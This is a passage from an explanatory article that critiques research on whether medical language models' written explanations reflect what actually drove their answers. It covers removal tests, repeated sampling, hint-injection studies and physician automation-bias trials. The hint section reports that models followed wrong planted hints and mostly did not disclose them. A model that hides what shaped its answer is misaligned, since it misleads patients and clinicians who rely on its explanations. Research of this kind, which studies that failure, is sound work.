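For the mechanic with small pupils, sweating and wheezing, suppose the odds of pesticide poisoning are 1 to 10 before the model considers these findings, and each finding multiplies the odds by 10. With all three, the odds are 100 to 1, a probability of 99%. If the researchers delete any one finding, the odds fall to 10 to 1, or 91%, and the model still recommends atropine. The explanation would therefore score zero on the removal test, although the model used all three findings as the explanation described.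 The researchers would have to delete two findings at once to bring the probability down to 50%.

Afolabi and colleagues print a question with this problem. A baby boy has repeated infections, silver hair and white blood cells with large microbe-filled cavities, which together point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. The researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence said that he had been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections, so the model still had that information.

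Bolla and colleagues found that deleting terms changed the answers of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, only 3.5% of the time on easy questions and 38.2% on hard ones. They see this as a sign that the model takes shortcuts on the easy questions, but a model that used every clue could show the same pattern. Exam writers often supply several clues to the same disease so that the question has one clear answer, and this redundancy should be greatest in the easier questions, which models usually get right. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that deleting a term can leave redundant clues in place.

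Bolla and colleagues' worked example has a different flaw. A newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving her heart. GPT-4o-mini inferred DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can cause hypoparathyroidism (a shortage of parathyroid hormone), and chose low levels of that hormone as the likely finding. It cited five concepts: the facial features, the heart defect, the mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. Bolla and colleagues report that only three of these changed the answer when removed, namely the heart defect, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, and they score the explanation three out of five.

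But DiGeorge syndrome is the model's conclusion and hypoparathyroidism is its answer in different words, so neither is a finding in the case. If the researchers deleted nothing, the answer must have changed for some other reason, such as chance. If they deleted the option about the hormone, the model could no longer choose it. Neither result would be evidence that the concepts had produced the original answer.

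Without the two conclusions, the score is one out of three. Even the result for the heart defect is uncertain, because the model also changed its answer after one of three rewordings meant to keep every clinical detail.

### How often would the answer have changed anyway?

A language model can give different answers to the same question. If it gives one answer in 90% of runs and another in 10%, two runs chosen at random will disagree 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. If a removal test compares only one answer from before the deletion with one from after it, these disagreements will look like effects of the deletion.

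Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times without removing anything, and reported how often each model gave its most common answer. As a rough check, the last column of the table uses those figures to estimate how often two ordinary runs would disagree. The estimate is a range because it depends on whether the inconsistency is concentrated in a few questions or spread over many.

| Model | Answer changed after a removal | Two ordinary runs disagree |
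|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 33% | 8% to 15% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 8% to 15% |
| MedGemma | 23% | 4% to 8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 17% to 30% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 9% to 17% |
| OpenBioLLM | 28% | 27% to 45% |

For the first three models, removing a cited concept changed the answer much more often than chance would. For the last three, it may have had little or no effect beyond the model's ordinary inconsistency. OpenBioLLM, a small medical model, seems to change its answer about as often when someone repeats the question as when a cited concept is removed. This comparison assumes that the removal test and the repeated runs used the same degree of randomness. If the removal test used less, chance would explain fewer of its changed answers.

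Inconsistency could also produce the reported correlations. Across all models and questions, Bolla and colleagues found that the more consistently a model answered, the less often removals changed its answer (rank correlation −0.47). They warn that a consistent answer may reflect a stable shortcut. But a strong negative correlation, unrelated to the explanations, would appear even if removals had no effect on a model. Its answer would never change on questions it always answers the same way, but on questions where it splits 70 to 30 between two answers, its answer would change by chance 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time.

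The correctness paradox could arise in the same way, since models' answers presumably vary more between runs on questions they get wrong. If two ordinary runs disagreed 10% of the time on questions with right answers and 30% on questions with wrong ones, that alone would produce a 20-point gap, slightly more than the 18.6 points observed. To test this, Bolla and colleagues would need to compare right and wrong answers that the models gave with equal consistency.

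Chance probably doesn't explain all of the changed answers. In the group of questions that MedGemma answered least consistently, removals changed 90% of its answers, while even a model choosing at random among five options would change its answer only 80% of the time. That group must be very small, though, because MedGemma gave its most common answer in 96% of runs overall.

Afolabi and colleagues did not repeat the original questions as a control, but another of their experiments suggests how unstable the answers were. They put three solved examples in the prompt and arranged their options so that the correct answer was always B, a pattern that had misled older models. Each model wrongly chose B on at most 2% of questions. Yet Gemini's accuracy rose from 87% with ordinary examples to 97% with the misleading ones, so at least ten of its 100 answers must have changed even though the cases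 kept all their findings. By comparison, removing a finding had changed its answers only 11% of the time.

### Comparing many answers instead of two

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this problem by collecting 50 answers to each version of a question. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 MedQA questions about patients. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, such as the patient's age, symptoms and test results, then rewrote the question with one concept missing. It did so for about ten concepts per question, whether or not the tested model's explanations had cited them. Unlike a test that removes only cited findings, this method can detect an important finding that an explanation leaves out.

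The effect of a concept is the difference between the answers before and after its removal:

effect = Σ P(answer after removal) × ln [P(answer after removal) / P(answer before removal)]

The sum covers all the answer options, and the effect is zero if the probabilities don't change. Suppose removing the mention of small pupils lowers the probability of atropine from 99% to 91% and raises the probability of one alternative from 1% to 9%. The effect is 0.91 × ln(0.91/0.99) + 0.09 × ln(0.09/0.01), or about 0.12. Atropine is still the most common answer, so a simple removal test would usually miss the effect.

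Matton and colleagues then measured how often the explanations implied that each concept had influenced the answer. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these rates and the concepts' effects. It is 1 if the rates rise in proportion to the effects and about 0 if the two are unrelated. They estimated the score with a statistical model that pools information across questions, since 50 answers is a small sample.

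GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 0.30. The explanations were informative but far from accurate. The ranking of the models is uncertain because the 90% intervals are wide, from 0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude.

One question asks the model to choose a long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, has low blood pressure and a slow pulse, insists that she is fat, and refuses food and fluids. Removing the statement that she was alert and oriented had the largest effect of any concept on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had effects of only 0.07 and 0.10. A doctor could not have told from those explanations that the patient's mental state on arrival influenced the recommendation.

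Repeated sampling doesn't completely solve the redundancy problem. If a model gives the same answer in all 50 runs before and after every removal, all the measured effects are close to zero, and the correlation mostly reflects small random differences. In the example above, the paper lists effects of only 0.02 to 0.04 for GPT-4o. This might partly explain why GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models, scored highest, since a model with less settled answers shows larger effects.

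The edited questions also contained mistakes. In a heart attack case, GPT-4o listed the patient's "reason for the medical visit" and "symptoms" as separate concepts, although both were the same chest pain, sweating and nausea. In another case, it deleted the ultrasound result showing a mass near the ovary but left the question asking where "this adnexal mass" came from. Matton and colleagues suggest that future work change several related concepts together.

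### Do medical explanations disclose a hint?

Afolabi and colleagues also added a hint naming a wrong answer, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", to the same 100 questions. ChatGPT chose the hinted option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Accuracy fell from 91% to 26% for ChatGPT, from 89% to 20% for Claude and from 87% to 13% for Gemini. The models may have taken the hint as an instruction, since it came from the person asking the question and was presented as the correct answer. That would make their wrong answers easier to excuse than their failure to disclose the hint.

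Claude's explanations acknowledged the wrong hint in 51 of the 100 cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's never did. Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time whether it acknowledged it (41 of 51 cases) or not (39 of 49). When the hint was right, Claude followed it every time and never acknowledged it.

The zeros for ChatGPT and Gemini are for short final explanations, not reasoning traces. The prompt allowed two to four sentences, and a program searched each explanation for phrases such as "based on the hint". Gemini 2.5 Pro always thinks before it answers, so it may have discussed the hint in a trace the researchers did not examine. Young found this gap between trace and final answer in GPT-OSS-120B. A patient who reads only the final explanation is misled whether or not the trace mentions the hint.

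Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, ran a much larger test with 1,804 medical questions, seven kinds of hint and seven models. The hints included a user's suggestion, a supposed clinical guideline and a claim about the model's own earlier answer. Each hint pointed to one of two chosen options, and the test produced about 189,000 responses. Another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and people checked a sample of its judgements.

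The reasoning model QwQ-32B acknowledged hints up to 84% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% for GPT-4o. This is further evidence that models trained to reason acknowledge hints more often, though they also write more. Without a hint, QwQ was less accurate than GPT-4o (78.2% against 82.8%). Ji and colleagues left OpenAI's o4-mini out of this measurement because it often gave no written reasoning. On average, models acknowledged hints about their own earlier answers less than 10% of the time. Models in Young's study also acknowledged this kind of hint least often.

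The exact percentages are less certain because of how the paper defines them. Its formula divides the number of acknowledged switches by the number of all hinted questions, including those where the hint didn't change the answer. A model could then score 84% only by following at least 84% of the hints, which is hard to reconcile with QwQ's above-average resistance to them. The researchers probably divided by the number of switches instead.

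They also report that more accurate models tended to have lower safety scores, which combine acknowledgement with resistance to hints. The correlation is −0.53, but with only seven models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in five.

### A better experiment

The removal studies and the hint study of Afolabi and colleagues all included a request for an explanation in the prompt, usually in a fixed format. A model told to list five key factors will list about five, even if only two determined its answer. A reasoning model's own trace might be more faithful, because the model can use it to work out the answer, or less faithful, because it is longer and contains ideas that the model later drops. Researchers would need to test the trace and the final explanation separately.

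They would first ask each question many times without changing it, to learn how much the answers vary. They would then remove a cited finding, and in a separate set of runs an uncited finding of similar length. The difference between the two shows what citing a finding tells the reader:

added effect = answers changed after removing a cited finding − answers changed after removing an uncited one

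If removing a cited finding changes 25% of answers, removing an uncited one changes 12%, and rerunning the same case unchanged changes 10%, the added effect of removing a cited finding rather than an uncited one is 13 points. A test that removed only cited findings would give 25%. If removing one particular uncited finding changes many answers, the explanation has left out something important.

To deal with redundancy, the researchers would also remove cited findings in pairs and all together. In the mechanic's case, the first removal would have little effect and the second a large one. A clinician would have to check that no other sentence repeats the deleted fact. Replacing a finding with its opposite would also help, because a text that never mentions the pupils gives the model less information than one that describes them as normal.

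A conclusion such as DiGeorge syndrome needs a different test because it appears only in the model's writing. The researchers could replace it in the trace with another syndrome and let the model continue, as Lanham and colleagues did with altered calculations. If the model then chooses a finding typical of the other syndrome, the written conclusion influenced its answer. These tests would be more informative on open cases that the model often gets wrong than on exam questions with many clues.

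### What doctors and patients notice

Readers have no such experiments to go by, so they can judge only how plausible an explanation is. Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the three models' replies to 30 questions from r/AskDocs, an online medical forum. The raters did not know which model wrote each reply. The table shows some of the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

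| Rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

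Physicians found the three models almost equally logical but not equally accurate, so how logical an answer seemed was a poor guide to whether its medical content was correct. Laypeople rated ChatGPT and Claude about equally trustworthy (3.98 and 3.91), although physicians considered Claude's replies less accurate and potentially more harmful. Laypeople found Gemini's replies easiest to understand, but physicians rated them lowest for accuracy. Laypeople did notice some differences in quality, since they also thought ChatGPT gave the clearest steps to take.

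The study was small, the raters agreed only moderately with one another, and most of the physicians were still in training. The prompt had asked the models for concise advice, so many replies may have contained little reasoning to judge. The researchers also did not know which replies were faithful, so the ratings show how plausible and useful the replies seemed, but not whether anyone could spot a misleading explanation.

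### What wrong advice does to accuracy

Trials that give clinicians deliberately wrong advice measure something closer to harm. In an early example, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023), 457 hospital clinicians judged whether patients with sudden breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The advice came from a model that read chest X-rays, not from a language model. Some of its predictions were systematically biased, for instance towards pneumonia in older patients. The trial also tested explanations, which were heat maps showing the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

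| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary predictions | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary predictions with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 points |
| Biased predictions with heat maps | −9.1 points |

Biased advice did much more harm than ordinary advice did good, and the heat maps did not significantly reduce that harm (estimated benefit 2.3 points, confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). This is discouraging even for faithful explanations, because the heat maps for biased predictions could highlight regions irrelevant to the disease, so a clinician could in principle have noticed the problem. A written trace is easier to read than a heat map and might reveal such a flaw more clearly, but it can also contain an argument for the wrong answer.

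Doctors have also made the opposite mistake with language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), physicians scored only two points higher with GPT-4 than without it on the trial's six unpublished cases, even though GPT-4 alone did much better than they did.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested what happens when physicians receive wrong advice from ChatGPT. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendation. All the physicians had been trained in using AI and were free to ignore the advice. One group received error-free advice on six cases, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, 50 physicians enrolled,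 and the graders did not know who had received which advice.

Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large. The physicians' training in AI did not prevent this harm, and without an untrained group, the trial can't show whether training reduced it. Both groups received written recommendations, so the trial can't separate the harm caused by the wrong diagnoses from the harm caused by the reasons given for them.

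*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which reports on a later randomised trial, describes the goal as trust calibration, in which doctors match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice. Explanations would help if they led doctors to accept more correct advice and reject more incorrect advice. Researchers could test this by giving every doctor the same mix of correct and incorrect diagnoses and randomly assigning each diagnosis no reasons, a short explanation or the full trace.

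A trial would have to report doctors' accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, because average accuracy can rise even when doctors become no better at noticing the model's errors. Suppose a persuasive explanation makes doctors adopt the model's diagnosis for ten more patients in every hundred, and the model is right about nine of those ten. If the doctors would otherwise have been wrong about those nine and right about the tenth, average accuracy rises by eight points, but they now misdiagnose the tenth patient because of the explanation.
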